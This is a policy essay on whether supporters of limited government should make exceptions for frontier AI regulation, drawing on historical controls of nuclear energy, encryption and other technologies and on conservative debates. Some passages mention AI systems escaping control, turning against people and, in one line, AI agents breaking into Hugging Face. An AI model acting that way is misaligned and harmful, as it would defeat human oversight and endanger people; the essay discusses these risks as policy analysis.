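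Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that Tabarrok was telling advocates something they already knew. They accept that regulation often goes wrong but think a world without it is in even more danger, just as surgery can be worth the risk for a patient who will otherwise die. Kokotajlo favoured only some kinds of AI regulation. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build a very powerful system in secret. He thought the schemes then under discussion, based on testing models and fixing the problems, ran a high risk of capture by the companies. One advantage he saw in a complete pause was that companies would find it harder to capture than a more complicated rule. If he is right, the risk of capture is a better argument against a complex licence than against a ban, even though a ban is the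 heavier intervention.

Some advocates hope that a treaty could overcome military rivalry. Broughel is sceptical, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for such proposals, has had only mixed success, with Iran and North Korea as continuing problems. He also claims, incorrectly, that the United States roughly met its target under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change without ever joining. The target was 7% below the 1990 level for 2008 to 2012, and Environmental Protection Agency figures put emissions in 2012 nearly 5% above the 1990 level. Governments did use a treaty to phase out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but industry had affordable substitutes for them. A government that wants a military lead has no substitute for frontier AI, so Broughel's doubts are reasonable despite his error about Kyoto.

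The International Center for Law & Economics predicts that politics would steadily turn even limited oversight of AI into extensive control. This reasoning would rule out disclosure duties as well as licences. But the same prediction could apply to police forces and tax offices, which most supporters of limited government keep and try to restrain. Anyone who rejects every AI rule on these grounds needs a reason to expect restraints to fail for AI in particular.

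### A government that needs fewer people

Rulers have always depended on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and taxpayers to earn the money, and all of them can refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting nearby did not shoot. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time and used well over 100,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million.

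A government that controlled frontier AI could replace many of the officials and soldiers it depends on. AI systems could read every message, and autonomous weapons could fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse. If AI also did most of the economy's work, the government could fund itself from data centres, as some governments do from oil, and would have less reason to please taxpayers. Someone who values limited government because it prevents tyranny can therefore argue that relaxing the limits is more dangerous for frontier AI than for any other technology.

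Thierer worries especially about speech. He cites Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free-speech organization, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself". A government that owned or supervised the developers would have many opportunities to influence the models' answers. The government can already interrupt people's use of AI. According to Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, the Trump administration abruptly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Huddleston and DeHaven want Congress to clarify the limits of such powers, but they accept voluntary safety frameworks.

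Many civil libertarians think the government's own use of AI is what needs restraint. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, from May 2026, defends Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Palantir's AI tools, it says, already help the government track undocumented immigrants. But it opposes regulation and a moratorium, and instead points to the example of the cypherpunks, privacy activists who protected people with encryption because they did not trust governments to obey their own rules. Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance, advises developers to build systems without a "head that the state can point a gun at". The article similarly says developers should train AI models to respect liberty.

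The comparison with encryption is weak in one important respect. An encryption program can run on a user's own computer, and knowing how it works does not let the police read the messages. A frontier model runs in large data centres owned by a company with a known address and a chief executive, which gives the government a point of control. Releasing the model's weights would remove that point of control, but it would also give the government a copy it could retrain to drop any libertarian values.

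Refusing to regulate developers would not keep the technology out of the government's hands either, because the government can buy it. *Reason* itself reports that OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". In the Anthropic dispute, a federal judge applied the First Amendment and ruled against the Pentagon. People who fear tyranny have good reason to want laws that restrict how the state uses AI, and such laws require no exception to limited-government principles. Broughel, who opposes most AI regulation, suggests that the discussion should perhaps start with government abuse.

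This fear rules out state ownership, exclusive government access to models and secret powers over their release. It also counts against a ban that requires officials to monitor computing everywhere. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) makes that objection to the bill's proposed department of AI. But a duty to publish test results gives officials little new power, and the results can warn the public about a dangerous project inside a company or an agency.

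### Restricting the models or protecting the targets

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, gives a more practical reason to refuse an exception. They accept that criminals will misuse AI but doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities from them, a policy they call nonproliferation. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, because its main techniques are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. To make the policy last, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and customers' access to closed ones, then decide which models and perhaps which research people may share. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could make all these controls ineffective.

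Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience: making likely targets harder to damage and quicker to recover. For software, this includes patching, rewards for people who report flaws, and defensive testing of hospitals, schools and power grids. For biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. They admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites.

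Suppose a hospital network needs ten months to repair the weaknesses that a new frontier model can find, and open-weight models catch up after six. If criminals can use the frontier model immediately, the hospitals are exposed for ten months. Keeping it from criminals until open-weight models catch up reduces the exposure to four months. If better funding cuts the repair time to five months, the same delay removes the exposure. Delay and resilience therefore work best together, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that well-run voluntary evaluations could give defenders more time. Their argument is much stronger against withholding a capability permanently than against a short review like the one in the June order. They also regard transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who are more alarmed about AI.

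Broughel argues more formally that resilience should be the default. He lists eight scenarios, which differ in whether human-level AI is possible, how dangerous it is and whether prevention is feasible. In his table, resilience is the better choice in four scenarios and either approach might be better in the other four, so prevention is never clearly better. But in two of the four scenarios that favor resilience, human-level AI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two prevention cannot work. The table leaves the question open in every scenario where AI is dangerous and prevention is feasible. Counting scenarios is also of little use to policymakers unless they know how likely each one is. Broughel concedes that strict limits would be reasonable if some AI software were likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

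Resilience policies also involve coercion. A compulsory screening rule would bind all companies that sell synthetic DNA and subject their honest customers to checks and delays. The burden is probably lighter than that of a ban on open-weight models, but it falls on people who have done no harm, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count as a mark of an extraordinary intervention.

Resilience also needs a capable state. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the government would have to pass laws, fund the work, coordinate its agencies and warn local organizations quickly about new threats. They admit that the US government is not known for doing this well. A licensing office might deal with only a handful of developers, whereas a resilience programme would have to reach about 6,000 American hospitals, as well as schools and water companies. Someone who rejects AI licensing because they think the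 government is incompetent should therefore have the same worry about resilience.

The dispute is partly about which capacity the government should build, and Henderson's concern about latent power gives some reason to choose resilience. Helping a clinic patch its computers gives officials little power over anyone, unlike the ability to block a model. The difference in power is smaller when the government collects software flaws, which it can exploit. America's National Security Agency found a flaw in Windows and kept it for its own use. Hackers later leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a 2017 attack based on that tool disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. A resilience programme would therefore need a rule requiring officials to report the flaws they find to the companies that can fix them.

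### If the AI systems are the danger

Hayek's defence of experiment assumes that people survive their mistakes. An entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses money, and others learn from the failure. If a developer lost control of a system and it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn. But officials would also know less about such a system than about a nerve agent. Chemists can check a nerve agent's recipe, while nobody has a reliable test of whether a very capable system would turn against people, so an agency would be licensing systems it could not properly assess. A ban requires less knowledge, though officials would still have to decide which systems it covers.

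Tabarrok's warning about military incentives becomes more serious if AI systems may act on their own. A government racing its rivals would train ever larger models, perhaps with less skill or interest in safety than the companies have. That is a strong reason to oppose a state-run project, but it doesn't show that private developers are safe. Tabarrok also claimed in 2024 that no government would consider regulating this danger, but members of Congress have since introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

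The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Kokotajlo, argued that the right policy depends on how likely a catastrophe already is. People who put the chance at 80% may demand controls so strong that the controls could cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments develop AI less safely than companies do. Those controls may not be worth the risk to someone who puts the chance at 10%.

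Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, estimated how much a pause would harm people alive today. About 56 million people, or 0.7% of the world's population, die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent most of those deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for them. That is 7% of the total risk for someone who estimates it at 10%, but less than 1% of the total for someone who estimates it at 80%. Kokotajlo guessed that a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett thought a pause might meet his threshold, but he doubted people's explanations of how it would make AI safer. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that AI will soon prevent most deaths, and it gives no weight to future generations.

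Fear of tyranny can be a reason to oppose strict control of AI or to support it. No government can rule through an AI system that it cannot control, but a frightened public might accept worldwide surveillance to prevent anyone from building such a system. Broughel counts a global totalitarian regime as an existential threat in its own right. One commenter on Tabarrok's post said he would rather see humanity die out than live in a stagnant totalitarian state, and suspected that advocates of strict control had never lived in one. Wei Dai replied that he arguably had, and that he supports a pause partly because he thinks advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely and wants time to prevent it.

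Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about people misusing AI, so their case for resilience does not cover a system that acts for itself. Some of their measures would still help, because repairing a server's flaws keeps out AI agents as well as human hackers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed weaknesses to exploit. Broughel advised waiting in 2023, partly because he expected early signs of trouble before any AI apocalypse. By his own standard, that breach is a reason to look again. Resilience would offer much less protection against a system that finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Defenders would then need equally capable AI systems to do the repairs, and would have to trust them.

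## What happened when states made exceptions for earlier technologies

Supporters of a narrow state role in frontier AI expect it to stay narrow, and their critics expect it to grow. Governments have made exceptions for dangerous technologies before, so both sides have some evidence to draw on. An exception can grow in two ways. It can outlast the emergency that justified it, or officials can apply it to things its creators did not have in mind.

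### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why emergency powers last. He divided each episode into five stages. Government grows at its normal rate until a war or depression makes it expand suddenly, and it stays large until the crisis ends. It then shrinks, and normal growth resumes, but from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached, which is known as the ratchet effect. Suppose a government spends 10% of national income and the share normally rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. A war pushes the share to 40%, and after the war it falls, reaching 15% by the fifth year. Without the war it would have been 11%, so the ratchet effect is four percentage points.

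Higgs cared more about what officials have the authority to decide than about how much they spend. A government that fights a war by raising taxes and hiring soldiers at market wages is doing more of what it already did. If it drafts the soldiers and fixes the price of steel, it gains a new kind of power. Higgs thought democratic governments prefer the second method largely because it hides the cost. Everyone can see a tax bill, but nobody adds up what the draftees and steelmakers have lost. Afterwards, agencies and the people they benefit defend the new powers. Higgs put even more weight on a change in beliefs. Once people have lived under the controls and most of the horrors that opponents predicted have not happened, the controls come to seem normal.

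He found the pattern in several measures of the size of American government, and he traced particular powers from one crisis to the next. In 1917, for example, Congress let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency during the war, and Franklin Roosevelt used the same law in 1933 to close the banks. Econlib's *Government Growth* adds the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. The Biden administration based its reporting rule for AI developers on another such law, the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and which Congress has renewed more than 50 times.

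The main criticism of Higgs is that government would have grown anyway. In a post on Econlib (2014), the economist Bryan Caplan recalled believing Higgs for over a decade, until Tyler Cowen pointed to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet built one of the largest governments in the rich world. Caplan then found that the Second World War had raised the government's share of the economy by 25 percentage points in Sweden, compared with 35 in the United States, because staying neutral cost Sweden almost as much as fighting cost other countries. Cowen replied that this weakened Higgs's case further, since Swedish spending had afterwards returned to its long-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend itself had become steeper in the 1930s. A reader remarked that the result depends on where the trend line starts, and Higgs complained that the discussion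 had little to do with what he had written.

Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested the ratchet more carefully, using Swedish and British data from the early nineteenth century onward. In their version, a ratchet exists if recessions raise the government's share of the economy more than booms lower it. They found an asymmetry in Britain after 1948, but it came from rapid spending growth in good times. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth. Econlib's *Government Spending* objects that a ratchet cannot explain why American spending was stable before 1929 or why it grew steadily after 1953. Cowen (2021), in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, attributes part of government's growth to better communications and organization, which made large institutions of every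 kind possible from the late nineteenth century.

These objections are strong against the claim that crises explain most of the growth of government, but Higgs did not make that claim. They also concern spending, which is a poor guide to power. The Independent Institute, which still defends his framework, reports that federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The population more than doubled in that time, so there are fewer federal employees per head, but few people would say that the federal government decides less than it did in 1950. An agency that licensed frontier AI models would account for very little of the budget. It is more useful to trace what happened to particular powers.

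### Nuclear energy

The United States developed the atomic bomb in secret, at a cost of about $2 billion in public money. After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the production and use of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) a government monopoly. The law review article *Nuclear Power* explains that the government owned all such material, including any produced in the future. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran the system.

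The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about atomic weapons and fissionable material as secret from the moment it came into existence, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who privately worked out a new way to enrich uranium would have been holding restricted data before he had told anyone. Passing it on in order to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Yet the Act also listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946).

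Business interests attacked the section on patents most fiercely. A patent requires the inventor to publish how the invention works, which Congress could not allow for a bomb. The Act therefore revoked all patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and compensated the owners. If an invention also had other uses, as a vacuum pump does, the owner lost rights only over its atomic uses. For some other atomic inventions, the commission could force the owner to license competitors for a reasonable fee. President Truman had asked for compulsory licensing in a February 1946 letter (Truman Library, 1946), arguing that it would spread the benefits while royalties kept private companies interested.

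The National Association of Manufacturers and the American Bar Association were among the objectors. Critics called the patent section socialistic and predicted the end of free enterprise. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, by Newman and Miller, reports that a former assistant patent commissioner told a House committee that the section's drafters had copied it from the Soviet constitution. At one stage the House replaced the section with a version that made no provision for secrecy, although it was also voting for the death penalty for leaks. Newman and Miller had worked on the legislation and enjoyed mocking its opponents, so their account is partisan. But it suggests that many of the House's defenders of private property worried much less about the freedom to publish.

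Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado, a conservative Republican, defended the patent section. According to the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, he argued that taxpayers had paid for the technology and that private companies should not profit from it at their expense. This was closer to applying limited-government principles than to making an exception to them, because the state was keeping something it had bought. The argument would not apply to frontier AI, which private investors have mostly paid for.

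Most Manhattan Project scientists also opposed an earlier bill, according to the Nuclear Museum. Drafted in the War Department, it would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over further development. The law professor Edward Levi complained that it would make the government the judge of how research is best done, an objection close to Hayek's point about knowledge. The scientists won a civilian commission, but Congress toughened the secrecy rules as the later bill went through. The Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946) reported that the House also voted 99–94 to remove a provision for sharing information about industrial uses with other countries, which one Ohio Republican described as a promise to give away industrial secrets.

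The government's nuclear monopoly lasted eight years. By the early 1950s, critics were complaining that the law left too little room for private companies, concentrated on weapons and kept too much secret, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. President Eisenhower wanted a civilian industry, and the 1954 Act let licensed private companies build and own reactors. The government subsidized the research and kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

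Private ownership of reactors led to new state support. Insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress added $500 million of public cover and capped the industry's liability at the total. Congress set the scheme to last ten years but has extended it every time it came up for renewal, most recently in 2024, when it extended the scheme until 2065.

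The licensing system is now more than 70 years old, and the 1954 Act, as amended, remains the basis of American nuclear regulation. In a commentary, the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education attributes the survival of many provisions of the 1946 law in 1954 to bureaucrats' reluctance to give up control. That may be part of the explanation, but reactors can still melt down and plutonium can still be used in bombs. Because these dangers remain, the system's survival is not clear evidence of a ratchet.

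Automatic secrecy also covers work that private people do with their own money, so its survival is better evidence. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced it together from interviews and unclassified sources. Six months later a newspaper published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the secrecy rule was constitutional. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately. Secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project and tested its first weapon in 1949. The difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium has probably done more to limit the number of nuclear states than secrecy has.

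Nobody extended state ownership from uranium to chemicals or computers, but a related power to keep inventions secret did spread, in a way that closely fits Higgs's pattern. Newman and Miller describe a First World War law that let the Patent Office keep inventions secret in wartime. Congress broadened the law in 1940, and in 1951 it made the power available in peacetime, for inventions in any field. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two privately invented encryption devices at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The office withdrew the orders after public protests. About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s.

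### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required an arms export licence. In the early 1990s, software companies could easily get permission only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits long, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such product in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations. Americans could buy versions with 128-bit keys, which have too many combinations for any computer to search.

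In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a program called PGP, which put strong encryption on home computers. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal officials opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether he had illegally exported a munition, and closed it in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code (the instructions as a programmer writes them) as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Supporters later exported a newer version on paper and scanned it into a computer overseas.

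The Clinton administration also tried to shape the market at home. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half. Police with legal authority to tap a call could collect both halves and listen. Use of the chip was voluntary, but the administration hoped that government purchases would make it the standard. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could block police access. The chip checked that a call carried the data the police would need, but the check had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer needed less than an hour to find fake data that would pass. Hardly anyone except the government bought phones with the chip.

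Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, brought the legal challenge. Officials had told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish a short encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government cannot require a licence to speak. The trial judge agreed. So did a panel of the federal appeals court in May 1999, by two votes to one, but the full court withdrew that ruling a few months later to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein therefore never got a final ruling that the old system was unconstitutional.

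The risk of a large defeat in court was only one of the pressures on the government. Businesses wanted encryption for online shopping and banking, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign ones. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. More than half the members of the House co-sponsored a bill by the Virginia Republican Bob Goodlatte to relax the controls. Software was also easy to copy, so the controls mostly hindered honest exporters while anyone abroad could download PGP. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. Without commercial demand, a court victory might have freed academics like Bernstein from the controls but left companies needing licences.

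The new freedom survived a serious crisis, contrary to what Higgs's theory would suggest. Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for requiring encryption products to give the government a way in, but he dropped the idea within about a month. Officials had other ways to get access to communications, however. A 1994 law made telephone companies design their networks so that police could tap them, and regulators extended it to broadband in 2005. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year to get weaknesses into commercial products, partly by influencing their design. For someone who wants a state bound by public rules, the NSA's secret program may be worse than the export licensing rules, which companies could at least read and challenge in court.

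### Bomb-making instructions and embryo research

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use the proposal as a warning against overreaction because its first draft covered any such information. The Justice Department advised that a ban would be constitutional only if it was limited to people who meant to help a crime or knew that they were helping one. Although the danger remained, Congress passed a law along those lines in 1999, punishing the harmful conduct without restricting everyone else. A chemistry teacher can still legally explain explosives, but someone who gives the same explanation to a man he knows is planning an attack can go to prison for up to 20 years.

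For embryo research, by contrast, Congress mainly restricted its own spending. Since 1996 it has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The ban expires each year with the spending law that contains it, and Congress has kept renewing it. Presidents have interpreted it differently. In 2001 George W. Bush limited funding for embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, and Barack Obama lifted this limit in 2009. Two researchers sued to stop Obama's policy and lost on appeal. Private laboratories could continue this research throughout, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. The House voted 265–162 in 2001 to make human cloning a crime, but the Senate never passed a ban, partly because its members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. A libertarian needs no exception to support a limit on funding, since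 she would prefer the government to fund less research anyway, but she would need one to support a criminal ban.

### What the cases suggest for AI

| | Nuclear energy | Encryption | Bomb-making instructions | Embryo research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical bottleneck** | Strong: enriched uranium and plutonium | None for software | None for the information | Partial: eggs, embryos and laboratories |
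| **Civilian demand** | Small in 1946, larger by 1954 | Very large by the late 1990s | Little organized demand | Researchers and patients |
| **Legal challenge** | No final ruling on automatic secrecy | Strong, on free-speech grounds | The threat of one narrowed the bill | Opponents of funding sued and lost |
| **Expiry date** | None for licensing or secrecy; liability scheme repeatedly extended | The law behind the later controls had expired | None | Every year, always renewed |
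| **What remained** | Licensing and much of the secrecy | Light export controls, plus covert methods | A narrow crime | A limit on federal money |

Expiry dates made the least difference. Congress renewed the liability scheme and the embryo rule whenever they were due to expire. When the Commerce Department's export-control law lapsed in 1994, President Clinton kept its controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it each year. In 1996 he moved commercial encryption to the department. Civilian demand made more difference, turning the nuclear monopoly into a licensing system within a decade and helping to remove most of the controls on encryption.

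AI chips resemble uranium more than software. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and nobody can copy a chip by downloading it. A government could therefore control them for decades. But power companies were almost the only civilian customers for enriched uranium, while advanced chips have buyers in every industry and a manufacturer with a strong interest in selling to them. The encryption case suggests that this kind of commercial pressure weakens controls, and the approval of chip sales to China has already weakened them to some extent.

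Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, no government can recall the copies, as with PGP. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive if each parameter takes up one byte. Unlike PGP, a model of that size needs a server full of expensive chips to run, so control over chips also gives a government some control over how people use copied weights.

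The law may protect model weights less than source code. The appeals judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and said that they were not treating all software as speech. A model's weights can be a trillion numbers, and nobody reads them for that purpose. The law on bomb-making instructions is also hard to apply to models, because it depends on what the person giving the instructions knows. When a model answers a would-be attacker, usually no person knows about it.

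A supporter of limited government who accepts controls on chips could reasonably cite the nuclear case against secrecy about AI research. The government can count and track chips without classifying what researchers discover. Automatic secrecy reached further into private life than any other part of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and it has outlasted state ownership of reactors and fuel.

These are only suggestions, because four cases prove very little. With four features to compare and four outcomes to explain, some feature will always seem to fit. All the cases are American, and the speech cases depend on a constitutional protection that is unusually strong in the United States. The choice of cases also matters, since opponents of AI controls like to cite encryption, while supporters cite nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor, to their credit, also mention dynamite, which they link to lasting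 growth in FBI surveillance.

Scientists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and in 1976 the US government issued strict safety rules for such research when it provided the funding. It relaxed most of the rules within about six years, without a court defeat or widespread illegal copying, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared. This suggests that the actual danger of a technology affects how long controls last, a factor the table leaves out. Nuclear controls may have lasted because nuclear weapons stayed as dangerous as everyone thought in 1946, and encryption controls may have faded because the country could tolerate the harm. If so, how long an exception for AI lasts will depend heavily on how dangerous AI proves to be, and nobody can learn that from the history of other technologies.

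## Conservatives between free markets, national power and moral limits

Limited government is the main political commitment of libertarians and most classical liberals, but American conservatives have usually held it alongside others. In the 1950s and 1960s, the magazine *National Review* brought together religious traditionalists, supporters of free markets, and anti-communists who wanted a strong military. One of its editors, Frank Meyer, argued that the state should protect freedom and leave the teaching of virtue to families and churches, a view that a critic named fusionism. The alliance held partly because the Soviet Union was socialist, atheist and heavily armed, which gave each group a reason to oppose it.

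Frontier AI divides conservatives because private companies are building it, the armed forces want it, and many religious conservatives fear what it will do to people. Allies who spent decades opposing big government now give opposite advice about AI. Greg Conti of Compact has called this split "the most momentous determinant" of the American right's future, though that may be too strong, since the right also disagrees about tariffs and foreign wars.

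### National security and the race with China

Small-government conservatives question defence less than almost anything else the state does. A conservative who thinks an enemy could use frontier AI as a weapon therefore applies her principles when she supports export controls on chips, rules to stop spies from stealing models, and government tests of what a model could do in an attack. None of these measures requires officials to decide how Americans should use AI.

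Support for chip controls has continued even though the Trump administration approved large sales to China. In November 2026, members of both parties pressed for tighter controls in the year-end defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. A newspaper had reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer based in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Crowell & Moring thought Congress might restrict chip exports before the newly elected members took their seats.

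Rivalry with China is also the main conservative argument against restraining American developers. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. He told CNN that rushing to regulate AI would "lose the race to China", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Johnson supports guardrails but wants companies to be responsible for safety. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* calls "beat China" the White House's "master rationale".

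The strength of Johnson's argument against a measure depends on how much that measure would shorten the American lead. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. A 30-day review before release would shorten that lead by at most one month, and by less if they train the next model in the meantime. If the United States alone stopped for two years while Chinese developers kept their pace, China would end up 16 months ahead. That estimate is probably too high, because Chinese developers use American chips and learn from American models, so they would slow down too. The argument is still strong against a long unilateral halt, but it is weak against a short review. Export controls weaken it further by lengthening the lead, which gives developers more time for safety work.

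The argument also assumes that whoever wins the race will control the result. An American lead helps against a Chinese cyberattack, but it helps much less against a system that nobody can control, because such a system would threaten Americans wherever it was built. In that case a national-security conservative has reason to want an agreement with China. Ronald Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and allowed each other's inspectors to check. But a training run is harder to verify than a missile count because it looks much like any other work in a data centre, so a conservative who admires that treaty could reasonably doubt that an AI treaty would work.

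National-security reasoning therefore does not support restraints that might lose the country its lead, but it sets no comparable limit on state power. If officials decided that a secret government project would beat China fastest, someone who cared only about the race would have no reason to object. A conservative who also cares about limited government needs a separate argument against such a project, such as the risk of tyranny.

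### Vance on Hamilton and Friedman

Vice President JD Vance told the conservative commentator Michael Knowles on June 30, 2026, that economic policy on the American right was now "much more Alexander Hamilton than it is Milton Friedman" (The Daily Wire, *I've Never Said This In An Interview Before*, 2026). Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, recommended tariffs, subsidies and public works in 1791 to help young American industries compete with Europe. Friedman opposed all tariffs, subsidies and industrial policy. According to a list of Vance's remarks published by Rasmussen Reports, he called the change "obviously a good thing".

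Vance's explanation was partly religious. He said Friedman's ideas made more sense in the 1980s, when the United States still had powerful Christian institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance is wiser than his libertarian friends* (2026). He said laissez-faire with "Christian guardrails on everything" was very different from laissez-faire among today's globalized elites. He also told Knowles that the economy is a tool for serving human dignity, Berkemeyer reports in *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision In Interview With Michael Knowles*.

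This revises the limited-government position rather than making an exception for AI. Vance was talking about the whole economy, including trade and manufacturing, and he gave no date or condition for a return to Friedman. According to The New Republic, he made a similar complaint on Joe Rogan's podcast, saying that his own party's economic policies had made a generation of young people "kind of" attracted to socialism. Even if Vance still believes markets should be free as long as strong churches restrain people's behaviour, he has changed the principle, because Friedman did not make economic freedom depend on church attendance.

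The party has revised its view more than Vance has, since he may never have shared Friedman's. NOTUS's *J.D. Vance Is Rattling the GOP’s Old Guard* reports that as a senator he was open to a $20 minimum wage, wanted the government to break up Google, and praised Lina Khan, President Biden's choice to lead the Federal Trade Commission. It also finds that most Republican governors and members of Congress are still closer to Reagan on economics than to Trump or Vance. Republicans have largely accepted Trump's tariffs, but Vance was exaggerating if he meant that the whole party had changed its mind about markets. Liz Pancotti of the Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning think tank, told NOTUS that Vance may distance himself from orthodox economics in interviews but has never departed from it in his actions. The article notes that he supported Trump's 2025 tax law.

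Vance told Knowles that the country must stay competitive with China in AI while preventing social harm. He contrasted AI that helps to cure diseases with AI that promotes pornography, exploits children or concentrates power in large technology companies. The goal of national development removes an objection to state action but does not determine which action to take. A conservative who agrees with Vance could support subsidies for chip factories, cheap power for data centres and government stakes in AI companies, but also antitrust cases and rules to protect children. The subsidies would speed AI up, while some of the rules would slow it down.

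Hamilton's argument gives a little more guidance. He wanted to help young industries that foreign competitors could otherwise crush, and he usually thought it questionable to keep subsidizing long-established ones. The American frontier developers lead the world and attract enormous private investment, so they do not need that kind of help. The case for helping advanced chip manufacturing is better, since most of it takes place in Taiwan. Vance's standard of human dignity is much broader. It might justify action against a company that sells sexual chatbots to children, but officials could also use it to justify almost anything else they believed was good for families.

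### Moral limits and the wisdom of repugnance

The Washington Examiner's defence of Vance gives the usual libertarian reply, that government should leave it to families, churches and voluntary groups to form character. Many religious conservatives agree in general but doubt that families and churches can do this when companies design products to hold a child's attention. They have often supported laws against pornography and drugs, so they can favour restrictions on AI without changing their principles.

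The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank best known for defending free markets, launched a Council on AI Ethics on February 23, 2026 (Gervasini, 2026, *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*). M. Anthony Mills, who leads the council, had earlier asked the White House to set up a similar body. He argued in The New Atlantis' *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence* that federal regulation is not always the best response to technological change, and recommended George W. Bush's bioethics council, first chaired by Leon Kass, as a model. The institute's *AI Ethics Council* lists 19 members, including theologians, lawyers and technical experts, and states that they do not speak for the institute.

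In 1997, Kass argued against human cloning by appealing to "the wisdom of repugnance", the idea that strong revulsion can reveal a wrong that people cannot fully put into words. Boyd takes a weaker position in *Offloading Ourselves*, the council's founding document. He writes that gut reactions deserve attention and discussion but "may provoke more than they prove". His caution is sensible, because disgust has often misled people. Many Americans once felt it about interracial marriage, and Kass himself argued against in vitro fertilization in the early 1970s.

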